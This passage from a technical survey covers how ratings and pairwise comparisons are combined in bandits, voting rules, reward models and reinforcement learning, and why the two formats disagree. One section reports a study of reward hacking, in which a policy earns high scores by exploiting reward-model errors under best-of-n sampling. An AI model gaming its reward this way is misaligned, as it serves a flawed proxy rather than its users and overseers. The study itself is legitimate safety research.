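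For the same total worker time, ranking-regression predicted real prices much better than similar methods that used estimates alone. The improvement was smaller when predicting the workers' own average estimate. Real prices were on average $25 above the estimates. The theorems assume no such bias, so they don't guarantee the first result. For the linear method, 50 comparisons were enough because the listings had only ten features. After that, accuracy depended mainly on the number of price estimates.

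### Choosing repeatedly among options

A developer who wants to find the best of several chatbots while people are already using them faces a bandit problem, which involves choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Trying a poor option provides information but gives users worse service. The usual measure of this loss is regret, summed here over all rounds.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits*, let the learner request both a rating of one option and a comparison, or duel, between two options in every round. Their only assumption linking ratings to duels is that the option with the higher average rating wins more than half of its duels against the other. No formula has to relate the size of the rating gap to the win rate, so an option could trail by 0.01 in average rating and lose 90% of its duels, or trail by 0.5 and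 lose 51%.

Let g be how far a poor option's average rating falls below the best option's, and let h be how far the best option's chance of beating it exceeds one half. A weight α between 0 and 1 sets how much regret from ratings counts, and regret from duels counts 1 − α. Wang and colleagues prove that over T rounds, any algorithm that performs reasonably well on all such problems has a regret of at least about

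log T · Σ min(α/g, (1 − α)/h)

where the sum runs over the poor options. (This simple form assumes that the best option is also the most informative opponent in a duel.) Ruling out an option by ratings takes about log T / g² of them, and each costs g, so the total is log T / g. Evidence from duels adds to evidence from ratings. But since both evidence and cost grow in proportion to the number of trials, the cheapest plan for each option is to get all the evidence from the signal that costs less.

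Here is an example with two poor options and α = 0.5, leaving out the factor log T and constants:

| | Rating gap g | Duel gap h | Cost by ratings | Cost by duels | Cheaper signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Option C | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.67 | 10.0 | 1.67 |
| Total | | | 6.67 | 11.25 | 2.92 |

Two separate algorithms that share no information would have a combined total of 17.9. A learner that explored only through ratings and used the result to choose the duels would have a total of 6.67. Using the better signal for each option reduces the total to 2.92. Most of this reduction comes from the two signals being good at ruling out different options. If duels were better for both options, adding ratings would not reduce the total.

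### Two ways of sharing the information

The simpler of the two algorithms, elimination fusion, keeps a single list of candidates and tries them all equally often. It removes a candidate as soon as either ratings or duels show that it is worse than another. Ratings show this when the top of the candidate's confidence interval falls below the bottom of the leader's. Duels show it when the top of the confidence interval for the candidate's win rate against some other candidate falls below one half.

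This method wastes duels because it spreads them over all pairs, including pairs of poor options. Its guarantee depends on the larger of g² and h²/K, where K is the number of options. With 16 options, a duel gap of 0.4 therefore helps no more than a rating gap of 0.1.

Decomposition fusion tries to explore each option with the signal that adds less regret. The learner doesn't know the gaps in advance, so the algorithm tracks how much evidence it has about each option from each signal and chooses the signal at random. In each round it picks an option that needs more evidence. With probability (1 − α)² / (α² + (1 − α)²), it asks for a rating of that option and duels the option that currently looks best against itself. Otherwise it explores the option through the duel and asks for a rating of the one that currently looks best. At α = 0.5 the two cases are equally likely. At α = 0.9, where regret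 from ratings is weighted heavily, the algorithm explores through ratings about 1% of the time.

The regret of decomposition fusion matches the simple lower bound up to a constant factor. If using one signal adds no regret (α is 0 or 1), the algorithm explores only with that signal, and its regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs.

In one simulation with α = 0.5, sharing the candidate list reduced the regret of elimination by 81.3%. Decomposition had about 1/41 of the regret of elimination fusion, and it also beat two near-optimal algorithms that ran side by side without sharing information. All the feedback was simulated, and ratings and duels always put the options in the same order. If they favored different options, elimination could remove the highest-rated option because it lost its duels.

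### Using comparisons to narrow a search

Nobody can try every option in a continuous range, such as the settings of a machine. *Zeroth Order Non-convex optimization with Dueling-Choice Bandits* (Xu, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) uses comparisons to find a promising region, then searches that region with numerical measurements, which are harder to obtain. The method compares each candidate with randomly chosen options to estimate how often it wins, and discards regions where that rate is clearly too low.

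The comparisons may reflect a somewhat different quantity from the measurements. The method requires each option's shortfall from the best to differ by at most ζ between the two quantities. This is stricter than requiring the same ranking in that the shortfalls must be close in size, measured in a shared unit. It is looser in that the two signals may rank options of similar quality differently. The guarantee improves as ζ shrinks, since a smaller region remains to be searched. A second version of the algorithm starts with a low guess for ζ and doubles it as the search proceeds.

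On a standard test function with two inputs, the method did better than competing methods when a measurement cost more than a comparison, but worse than measurements alone when the two cost the same. Relative cost also mattered in SCoRa's simulations.

If the comparisons reflect exactly the right quantity, measurements may be unnecessary. Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons alone then find the best option at the same rate as the same number of measurements would. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) shows that when an option's chance of winning a comparison rises linearly with the difference in quality, comparisons achieve the best known rate for numerical feedback, up to logarithmic factors.

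### Asking voters for a few numbers

Voting theory starts from the opposite position, with complete rankings and no ratings. Each of n voters ranks m options, and the aim is to choose the option with the highest total value to the voters. Failure is again measured by distortion, here the worst-case ratio of the best total to the chosen option's total. For rules that use only rankings and make no random choices, distortion grows like m², even if each voter's values add up to 1.

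Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, let the rule also ask each voter for the numerical value of a few options. The simplest version asks about each voter's top λ options, counts all other values as zero, and picks the option with the highest total. Its distortion is at most

1 + (m − 1)/λ

To prove this, suppose the method picks y although x is best. The values that voters revealed for x add up to no more than those for y, because y won. A voter who revealed no value for x ranked it below λ options whose values they did reveal, so that voter values x at no more than the average of those λ values. Summed over voters, the hidden value of x is at most 1/λ of the total value revealed for the other m − 1 options, none of which has a higher revealed total than y.

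Asking every voter only about their favourite therefore limits the distortion to m. If raters rank nine responses to a prompt, as some of InstructGPT's labellers did, and also give values for their top three, the limit is about 3.7.

With many options, the rule can make better use of the ranking through binary search. A voter first gives the value of their favourite option. The search then finds the last option in their ranking that is worth at least, say, a hundredth as much. At each step, the voter values the middle remaining option, which rules out half the list. Every option ranked above this cut-off must be worth at least that much too, so about 14 questions place a lower limit on the values of thousands of options. The rule assigns them that minimum and assigns zero to everything below the cut-off. With m options and k cut-offs, it takes about k · log m questions and keeps the distortion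 below 2 · m^(1/(k+1)).

For 10,000 options, the limits on distortion are:

| Questions per voter | Asking about the top options | Binary search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | not applicable |
| About 15 | About 670 | 200 (one cut-off) |
| About 43 | About 230 | 20 (three cut-offs) |

The simple method can be better for small sets. With 100 options and eight questions, its limit is about 13, compared with 20 for binary search.

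With m options, on the order of log² m questions are enough to keep the distortion below a constant that does not depend on m. Caragiannis and Fehrs prove in *Beyond the worst case* (2023) that at least on the order of log m questions are necessary. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) reports a conjecture by Amanatidis and colleagues that on the order of log m questions would also be enough.

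Asking each voter even two questions can reduce the distortion a lot. *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2022) shows how to bring it down to about √m this way, if the number of options is at least proportional to the number of voters. That condition fits a setting where a few people judge many AI outputs. With two questions, no method that avoids random choices can do better by more than a constant factor.

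These are worst-case limits, but rankings can also do badly on average. Caragiannis and Fehrs study voters who independently value each option at either 1 or 0, with the same probability of a 1 for every option. For some values of that probability, every rule that uses only rankings has an average distortion proportional to m, which is roughly as bad as picking an option at random. Asking each voter one well-chosen question reduces the average distortion to a constant.

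The size of the gain depends on the problem. When a group elects a committee of two or more and each voter's costs behave like distances, rankings alone can't guarantee any finite distortion. Pulyassary and Swamy (2025), in *Constant-Factor Distortion Mechanisms for k-Committee Election*, achieve constant distortion with on the order of log k · log n questions per voter, where k is the size of the committee. For pairing people in stable matches, *The Distortion of Stable Matching* (2026) shows that one question per person reduces the distortion to 2, but reducing it further takes at least on the order of log n questions per person.

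### What the numbers must mean in voting

The rankings in these results need only follow each voter's own values, but using the numbers requires a strong assumption. The rule adds values across people, so a 10 from one voter must mean as much as a 10 from another. It also uses ratios such as "a hundredth as much", so the scale needs a true zero as well as a common unit. Star ratings have neither, and sums of money have a true zero but no common unit, because a dollar is worth more to a poor voter than to a rich one.

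The guarantees still hold, with worse constants, if every answer is within a constant factor of the truth, such as at most twice too high or too low. Amanatidis and colleagues also show that voters can answer yes-or-no questions such as "Is A at least three times as good as B?" With on the order of log² m of these questions per voter, the distortion again stays below a constant. This version assumes that each voter's values add up to 1, so someone who cares a great deal about the outcome counts no more than someone who hardly cares.

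### Which results reach deep reward models

The proofs assume very different links between the two signals:

| Method | How the signals must agree | What the numbers must mean | What the second signal saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking-regression | Same order, with few mistakes | The average rating is the target | Ratings needed no longer grow exponentially with the number of features |
| Linear regression with comparisons | Same order on most pairs | The average rating is a weighted sum of features | Ratings needed no longer grow with the number of features |
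| Dueling-reward bandits | Same order on every pair | The best option has the highest average rating | Each poor option costs only the cheaper signal |
| Search with values and duels | Similar shortfalls from the best option, within ζ | Sizes of differences count | Expensive measurements cover a smaller region |
| Value questions in voting | Each ranking follows that voter's own values | One unit and a true zero for all voters | One question per voter cuts distortion from the order of m² to m |

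Engineers usually build a deep reward model by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number, a weighted sum of features that the rest of the network computes. The linear result therefore comes closest to practice. It applies if the developer trains only the last layer and the features roughly follow the distribution that the proof assumes. With a few thousand features, comparisons could then reduce the number of ratings needed by a factor of thousands. But training normally changes the features too, and none of these theorems covers that case.

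The guarantee for ranking-regression is almost useless at this scale, since n^(−2/d) is still about 0.99 with 4,000 features and a trillion ranked items. The method may still work better than its guarantee, as it did on the photographs, which had 128 features computed by a neural network. The formula gives 0.88 for about 4,000 ranked photographs, yet the ranking clearly helped, probably because real data vary in far fewer ways than the number of features suggests.

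The bandit and voting results can help a developer choose from a fixed set of options, such as which of several finished models to release or which of several responses to show. They don't produce a reward model, so they don't depend on how one is built. But they give no information about responses outside the set, so they can't supply the reward for training a policy that keeps producing new ones.

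## How do training systems use both signals, and what have they gained?

Developers train policies on both ratings and comparisons, mostly without a theorem to justify combining them. They can train one reward model on both signals, average the scores of separate reward models, or use both signals to update the policy directly. They report gains for most of these systems, but it is harder to tell whether the gains come from having two kinds of judgement, because a system trained on both has usually also been trained on more judgements than the systems it beat.

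### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Older public datasets contained ratings of some responses and comparisons of others, so a difference between a reward model trained on ratings and one trained on comparisons could come from the responses instead of the type of judgement. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) removed this problem in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by collecting both kinds of judgement on the same responses. Annotators working for NVIDIA read a prompt and two responses, and rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other attributes. They then had to choose the better response, with no ties allowed, and say whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

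Three to five people judged each pair. The team averaged the three preferences that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if these three were still far apart or averaged to no preference. That left 7,118 pairs.

The two signals mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Some of the agreement probably comes from the procedure, since the same person gave both judgements one after the other and could avoid contradictions. For the same reason, the errors in the two signals aren't independent, although a joint likelihood assumes they are.

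All the reward models started from Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some were trained to predict the ratings with a squared-error loss. Others were trained on the comparisons with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, a Bradley–Terry loss with a margin, or a Bradley–Terry loss weighted from 1 to 3 by the labeled strength of the preference, which Wang and colleagues call the scaled Bradley–Terry loss.

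The scaled loss changes the learned reward gap when labels on similar pairs conflict. Suppose 70% of the labels say that A is much better and 30% say that B is slightly better. The plain loss is smallest at a gap of log(70/30), or about 0.85. The scaled loss, which weights "much better" by 3 and "slightly better" by 1, is smallest at log((3 × 70)/(1 × 30)), or about 1.95. The gap now reflects the strength of people's preferences, but it no longer equals the log odds of their choices. It also depends on the weights the team chose. If "much better" had a weight of 4, the gap would be about 2.23.

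The team tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it scores the better response higher, averaged over four categories.

| Comparison loss | Comparisons only | Ratings first, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| With a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

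A model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, so neither format had a clear advantage by itself. To combine them, the team started with this ratings model and trained it further on comparisons. Only the scaled loss improved on the ratings model's score. The team then moved the parameters further in the direction that comparison training had moved them, choosing the step size from nearly thirty values. This raised the score to 94.1, the highest on the public leaderboard in October 2024.

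Training in this order avoids the problem of units. The comparison loss depends only on differences between scores, so the scores can start out as ratings and move to any other scale. On the benchmark, the ratings ran from 0 to 4, but the final model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7. The method works without a conversion factor as long as what the network learned from the ratings is a useful start for predicting the comparisons.

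The reverse order, starting from the comparison model and then fitting the ratings, scored 92.2, lower than ratings alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the starting scores were so far outside the range from 0 to 4 that the squared errors were huge at first.

### Would more ratings have helped as much?

The team tested whether a second round of training on pairs would help regardless of the labels by turning the original ratings into pairs and using them for that round. The score was 92.9, no better than before, so the real comparisons did contain information that the ratings lacked.

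This still doesn't show that the new judgements had to be comparisons. The combined model learned from two sets of human judgements, while each of the other models learned from one. A second round of ratings on the same responses would have averaged out some of the errors in the first, but nobody tested how much that would have helped.

The gain is also small. If every pair counted equally, the rise from 93.0 to 93.7 would amount to about 20 of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs. For each method, the team tested up to four saved versions of the model on the benchmark and reported the best result. When they removed 42 training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark, the combined model's score fell to 93.3. They consider this change minor, but it is more than half the gain from mixing. Cleaning the data mattered at least as much as mixing. Keeping the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely lowered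 the score to 92.7, and also using all the annotations lowered it to 92.3.

Wang and colleagues compare the two-stage method to the usual practice of training a language model on example answers and then on preferences. They offer no theorem for the method.

They also used the best reward model to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Training with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the model's score from 55.7 to 85.0 on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 judges a model's answers against those of an older GPT-4. The same reward model raised the score only to 58.6 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a more elaborate algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The large improvement therefore depended heavily on the algorithm and can't be credited to mixing.

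One control used PPO with a different reward model, trained only on ratings, which led to an Arena-Hard score of 49.3, about nine points lower. But that reward model came from an older version of Llama, which could explain the difference.

### What harder benchmarks showed

NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, dropped the ratings. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected graded comparisons on 40,476 pairs of responses and trained reward models on them with the scaled loss. They call RewardBench "no longer relevant" because the best models exceed 95% and some of its correct responses can be identified by their formatting. They instead used two harder tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench includes pairs in which the wrong response differs from the right one by as little as a word, and JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

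They also used some of the reward models to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which scored 62.4 on Arena-Hard before training.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Arena-Hard after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, then comparisons (the 2024 model) | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 |
| Comparisons only, from the 2024 dataset | 77.3 | 68.6 | not tested |
| Comparisons only, new English data | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
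| Comparisons only, new multilingual data | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 |

The models in the first two rows were trained on the same set of comparisons, and the one trained without ratings did better on both benchmarks. The gap was widest on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong response is longer or better formatted. There, the model trained with ratings was right 48.0% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while the comparisons-only model was right 64.5% of the time. Because the comparisons-only model started from a newer version of Llama, these results don't show that the ratings did harm, but they do suggest that any benefit from the ratings was smaller than the benefit of a newer starting model.

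The last column also gives reason to doubt the benchmarks. The multilingual model had the best RM-Bench score but produced the weakest policy. The 2024 model produced a much stronger policy despite having the lowest scores on both benchmarks. This may be partly because each policy trained on the prompts from its own reward model's dataset. Even so, a one-point gain on a reward-model benchmark is weak evidence that mixing would improve the trained policy.

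### One network with two outputs

Training on both signals at once is also possible. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, use a language model to compute a list of features f(x, y) for each prompt and response. One set of weights, w, turns the features into a score for predicting comparisons. A second set, V, turns the same features into predicted ratings for several attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity. Engineers call these two outputs heads. The loss is

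−average of log σ(w·f(x, y⁺) − w·f(x, y⁻)) + average of ‖V·f(x, y) − s‖²

where s is the list of ratings. This looks like the simple sum of a rating loss and a comparison loss with λ = 1, but the two terms no longer contain the same function r. One head can learn a gap of 1 star and the other a gap of 2.2 units of choice noise for the same two answers, so the heads don't need a common unit. They only need to find the same features useful.

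Joint training improved both heads. These are the RewardBench scores with Gemma, a small language model with 2 billion parameters:

| Training data | Comparison head, alone | Comparison head, joint | Rating head, alone | Rating head, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 comparisons and 20,000 responses rated by people | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| 400,000 comparisons and 240,000 responses rated by GPT | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |

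Safety questions accounted for more than half of the comparison head's first gain. On the hardest chat questions, even the jointly trained head was right only 44% of the time.

The joint model was trained on more data than either single-signal model, but the amount of data doesn't fully explain its gains. The comparison head scored 71.0 when trained on 40,000 comparisons and 20,000 human-rated responses, but only 68.2 when trained on 400,000 comparisons alone. The rated responses therefore helped more than 360,000 extra comparisons. This could be because they were ratings, or because they came from HelpSteer2, a carefully filtered dataset. Converting the same ratings into pairs and adding them to the comparisons would separate the two explanations.

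Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, joint training gives each head a lower mean squared error than training it alone. They assume that one set of features is right for both signals and that training finds the maximum-likelihood estimate, which nobody can guarantee for a large neural network. The gain comes from having more data. Each head's data helps determine the features that both heads share, and further comparisons carrying the same amount of information would help too.

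A second theorem links the heads directly. If the two signals are positively correlated, then for every response

average predicted rating ≥ c · (comparison score) − ε

for some constants c and ε. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a high comparison score guarantees respectable ratings. How much it guarantees depends on ε. If c is 0.5 and ε is 2, a comparison score of 4 guarantees an average rating of only 0. When the features are bounded, as the theorem assumes, an inequality of this form holds for any two linear heads if ε is large enough.

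The paper mainly studies reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model. One test used best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. As n grows, the chosen response is more likely to be one the reward model overrates. The researchers raised n to 405 and measured the true quality of the chosen responses with a larger reward model that stood in for human judges.

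This test used only ratings of responses that also appeared in the comparison data, so the joint model had extra labels but no extra texts. It clearly beat the model trained on comparisons alone, and its comparison head alone did about as well as the average of both heads. The ratings had evidently improved the features, so the system didn't need the rating head after training.

### Averaging separate reward models

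Zhang and colleagues also trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, then averaged their scores. In the best-of-n test, the averaged score did worse than the comparison model alone. They blame the ratings model, which was weak because it had little data. A difference in scale could also have contributed, since in a plain average the model whose scores are more spread out has more influence on which response wins.

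Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, deal with units explicitly. They simulated six types of feedback in ten environments, including simulated robots and driving tasks. Besides ratings from 1 to 10 and comparisons, the types were demonstrations of good behaviour, corrections of a given behaviour, values assigned to groups of similar situations and actions, and comparisons between such groups. Each type had its own reward model. The combined reward was

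(1/6) Σ (rₖ − mₖ) / dₖ

where rₖ is the score from reward model k, and mₖ and dₖ are the running mean and standard deviation of its scores.

This puts all six on a common scale by assuming that one standard deviation matters equally in each. Suppose one reward model scores behaviour A 10 points above B, and another scores B 0.1 points above A. If their standard deviations are 5 and 0.05, each gap equals two standard deviations and the two cancel out, even if the second model's scores are mostly noise. The models' relative weights also shift during training, because the running statistics depend on the policy's current behaviour.

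Subtracting the mean can also cause problems. A walking robot that falls may end the task and lose all later rewards, so lowering every reward by the same amount means it loses less by falling.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the ensemble matched the best single type of feedback and clearly beat the average type, but on Walker2d, a simulated walker, it did no better than the average type and sometimes worse. Metz and colleagues also tried giving less weight to reward models whose predictions for a situation were uncertain, but the ensemble still sometimes failed.

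Their preliminary runs on HalfCheetah hint at when combining feedback types helps. Corrections were the weakest type, and every pair they tested without corrections did better than either of its types alone. Equal-weight averaging does not limit the influence of a weak type, and a combination of four types that included corrections did relatively poorly.

No theorem covers the averaging, and the experiments don't separate the effect of mixing feedback types from that of having more data. Each reward model had about 10,000 labels, so the ensemble drew on roughly 60,000. Averaging can also help when all the models learn from the same type of feedback. In the preliminary runs, replacing one network with several of this kind let agents that learned from comparisons match an agent trained on the true reward, although it made agents that learned from ratings worse. A fairer baseline would be six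 reward models trained on 60,000 comparisons.

The simulation also made ratings and comparisons easier to combine than they would be with real feedback. Both came from the same true reward, and each of the ten rating grades covered an equal range of it.

### Updating the policy from comparisons and rewards

The Dual-Feedback Actor, an algorithm by Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, brings the signals together in the policy update. It has no reward model for comparisons. Instead, the probabilities with which the policy chooses its actions also serve as predictions of which action a person would prefer. If a person in state s prefers action a to action b, the loss is

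−log σ(α · [log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)])

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses a, and α is a positive setting. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with α · log π in place of utility. If the policy chooses a 60% of the time and b 20% of the time, then with α = 1 it predicts that people prefer a with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. With α = 0.2 the same policy predicts about 55%. Training on a person's preference for a makes the policy choose a more often.

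The theorem links this loss to entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how random they are. The bonus for randomness keeps the agent exploring. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward, bonus included, if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The theorem assumes that people choose according to

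P(a preferred to b) = σ(β · [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)])

The number β measures how reliably they pick the better action. The comparison loss is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so for every pair of actions

α · [log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)] = β · [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

The policy's probabilities must therefore be proportional to exp((β/α) · Q(s, a)). This is the policy that maximises reward plus the bonus when λ = α/β. For example, suppose there are only two actions, action a is worth 1 more than action b, β = 1 and α = 0.5. People choose action a 73% of the time, while the trained policy chooses it 88% of the time.

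The assumption about people is demanding. A person comparing two chess moves would have to judge them by how the game would go under the best later play, with an allowance for the randomness bonus, rather than by how good the position looks now. People would also have to be equally reliable in every state. If β varied between states, so would the effective λ, and the policy would be more random wherever people found the choice difficult. Since Q depends on λ, the engineer must also set α to match a β that nobody has measured.

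### Where the numerical rewards go

When rewards are available, the Dual-Feedback Actor uses them to estimate Q, as many other algorithms do. It then pairs the action it chose in a past state with the action it took in the most similar state in its memory. The policy trains on this pair as if a person had preferred the action with the higher estimated Q.

The algorithm therefore keeps the sizes of rewards when it adds them up over time, so it can still learn that a small loss now is worth a large gain later. But the policy update uses only the winner of each comparison, which turns cardinal feedback into ordinal feedback at the step where the policy has to trade one state off against another. A lead of 0.1 and a lead of 100 produce the same pair, so the pairs don't show which states matter more.

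This conversion also violates the theorem's assumption that the worse action sometimes wins, and wins more often when the gap is small. Here the action with the higher estimate always wins. If a beats b every time, the loss keeps falling as the probability of b approaches zero, so no policy that still tries both actions minimises it. The randomness guaranteed by the theorem would then have to come from errors in the estimates or from stopping training early. Letting the action with the higher estimate win with probability σ(β · gap) would fix this and preserve information about the sizes of the gaps.

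Khorasani and colleagues tested the Dual-Feedback Actor on six simulated control tasks against soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for entropy-regularised learning. Both ran for 10 million steps with five random seeds. The Dual-Feedback Actor matched or beat SAC on four walking, hopping or swimming tasks. It also learned to drive a car up a hill, for which the researchers found no SAC settings that worked. Its progress was smoother too, which they attribute to the pairs filtering out noise.

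Both algorithms saw the same rewards, so extra data can't explain these results. But the experiments used no human feedback, so they show the effect of turning rewards into pairs rather than of combining two signals. SAC may also have been at a disadvantage, because both algorithms kept only the last 20,000 steps in memory and used networks with 64 units per layer, whereas Metz and colleagues gave their SAC agents 256. The researchers say that the results confirm the theorem, but the theorem assumes a separate probability for every action in every state, pairs sampled uniformly and noisy choices, and the experiments met none of these conditions.

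The second experiment used a grid of 25 cells, about half of which contained a random reward. The agent had 20 moves, and 40% of the time it moved in the opposite direction from the one it chose. Simulated annotators compared whole paths by their total reward. The Dual-Feedback Actor learned faster than methods that first fitted a reward model, even when one of them had twice as much data for that step, and it performed almost as well as an agent that knew the true rewards.

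A version of the theorem covers comparisons of paths, but it assumes the policy can freely set the probability of each path. In this grid it could not, because chance reversed many of the moves. Each label in the main test was also the majority vote of 500 annotators. If one path is better by only 0.2, a single annotator prefers it 55% of the time, but the majority prefers it about 99% of the time. The theorem relies on noise in the labels to recover the sizes of the gaps, and the vote removes nearly all of that noise. The researchers report the same pattern with fewer annotators.

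The best setting of α was 0.001, and performance fell when α was much smaller. Khorasani and colleagues say that the policy then became too random, but according to the theorem, a very small α makes the policy almost deterministic. Training probably stopped long before it reached that policy, because the gradient shrinks in proportion to α.

The design can use human comparisons and pairs made from rewards in the same update, but neither experiment combined them. Combining them would bring back the problem of units. Suppose people prefer action a to b 73% of the time, a ranks higher in every pair made from rewards, and the two sources supply equal numbers of pairs. The pooled share for a is about 87%, so with α = 1 the policy learns a gap of 1.9 in log probability, compared with 1.0 from the human comparisons alone. With twice as many pairs from rewards, the gap would be about 2.3. How strongly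 the policy favours a would then depend on how many pairs each source supplied, even though both sources rank a above b.

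## What happens when ratings and comparisons disagree?

Ratings and comparisons often put the same answers in different orders. In the best-known study of this, *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons of the same responses from a small language model, then converted the ratings into comparisons to check whether the two matched. The two formats disagreed on about 60% of the pairs, but in most of these cases one format had a tie and the other had a preference.

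### What the 60% consists of

For 500 pairs of responses, thirteen crowd workers rated each response on its own from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the two responses in each pair, with "equal" as an option. The researchers pooled three people's judgements for each item. They also had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, judge about 42,000 pairs in both formats. It made each comparison twice, with the order of the responses swapped the second time, and the researchers counted contradictory replies as "equal".

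| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

People's ratings and comparisons gave opposite winners on about one pair in seven. But only 41.5% of the pairs had a winner under both formats, and the winners differed on about a third of those, compared with the half expected by chance.

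Much of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons may be ordinary disagreement between people. The human ratings and comparisons agreed 63% of the time, if a tie in only one format counts as half a match. Using the same rule, Bansal and colleagues found that one person's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. So people who did the same task disagreed about as much as people who did different tasks. The format probably still adds some disagreement, because the ratings and comparisons each pooled three people's answers, which should have raised agreement between them above that level. Nobody did both tasks, so the study doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves.

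The researchers also asked annotators to explain their judgements of 100 responses. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words using the word "peeling". Neither response had a blank. Raters gave the shorter response 4, 4 and 5, and gave the longer one 2, 1 and 2, listing the rules it broke. But two of the three people who compared the responses chose the longer one, and one of them called the shorter one "kind of boring in comparison". The raters seem to have checked each response against the instructions, while the people comparing looked for differences between the two. The paper's abstract describes a different pattern, in which raters reward dense responses and people making comparisons reward accuracy. A few examples can't show which pattern is more common.

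### Later studies

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested several newer AI judges on about 10,800 pairs and found that they also give conflicting answers. With a five-point scale, and again counting one-sided ties as conflicts, scores and comparisons conflicted on 23% of pairs for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 28% for GPT-4o, 37% for a small Llama model and 59% for a small model trained further on reasoning. The lower rates are probably partly due to the choice of pairs, because the researchers balanced their dataset across score levels, which makes clear differences in quality more common.

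Zhao and colleagues had the same experts rate and compare the same Chinese paintings, which removes the main weakness of the 2023 study. All five experts on a panel agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, but on only 28.7% when the researchers derived the comparisons from their ratings. The experts rated the paintings first, with reference paintings for each grade available, and compared them after a two-day break.

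Ratings and comparisons can almost always agree when one person gives both in one sitting, as in the HelpSteer2 data that Wang and colleagues collected for NVIDIA. A developer can therefore raise or lower the measured rate of disagreement by changing how people do the task.

### Four causes

Random noise is the simplest cause of disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% if they had called it "slightly better". AI judges are noisy too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) repeated each comparison 50 times with two small OpenAI models, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common one. A majority vote needed about 11 repeats to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. These pairs were deliberately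 close in quality, so verdicts would vary less on typical data. Averaging more judgements reduces this kind of disagreement.

Ratings often tie when a scale has few grades or most responses score near the top, and comparisons can break those ties. In the 2023 study, about 80% of the responses got more than 4 out of 7, and many got a perfect 7. Adding raters doesn't help if they all give both answers the top mark. A finer scale helps somewhat. *TrustJudge* used a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. Conflicts fell from 23% to 15% for the large Llama model and from 37% to 29% for the small one. But a judge may not use the extra grades. In the GPT-5 experiment of *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. When two responses tied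 but the reference labels favoured one, direct comparison picked the favoured response 78.5% of the time.

People also use the same scale differently. Among the painting experts, average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of ratings at the extremes (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this may reflect the paintings, since each panel judged a different category. Differences like these can reverse a result even if everyone is perfectly consistent. Suppose two people rate A 4 and B 3, and a third rates A 1 and B 5. A wins two of the three comparisons, but B has the higher average rating, 3.67 to 3. The average is misleading if the third person just tends to give extreme ratings, but the comparisons are misleading if that person really cares four times as much about the difference between A and B. The data would be identical in both cases, so they can't show which explanation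 is right, and recruiting more people in the same proportions wouldn't help.

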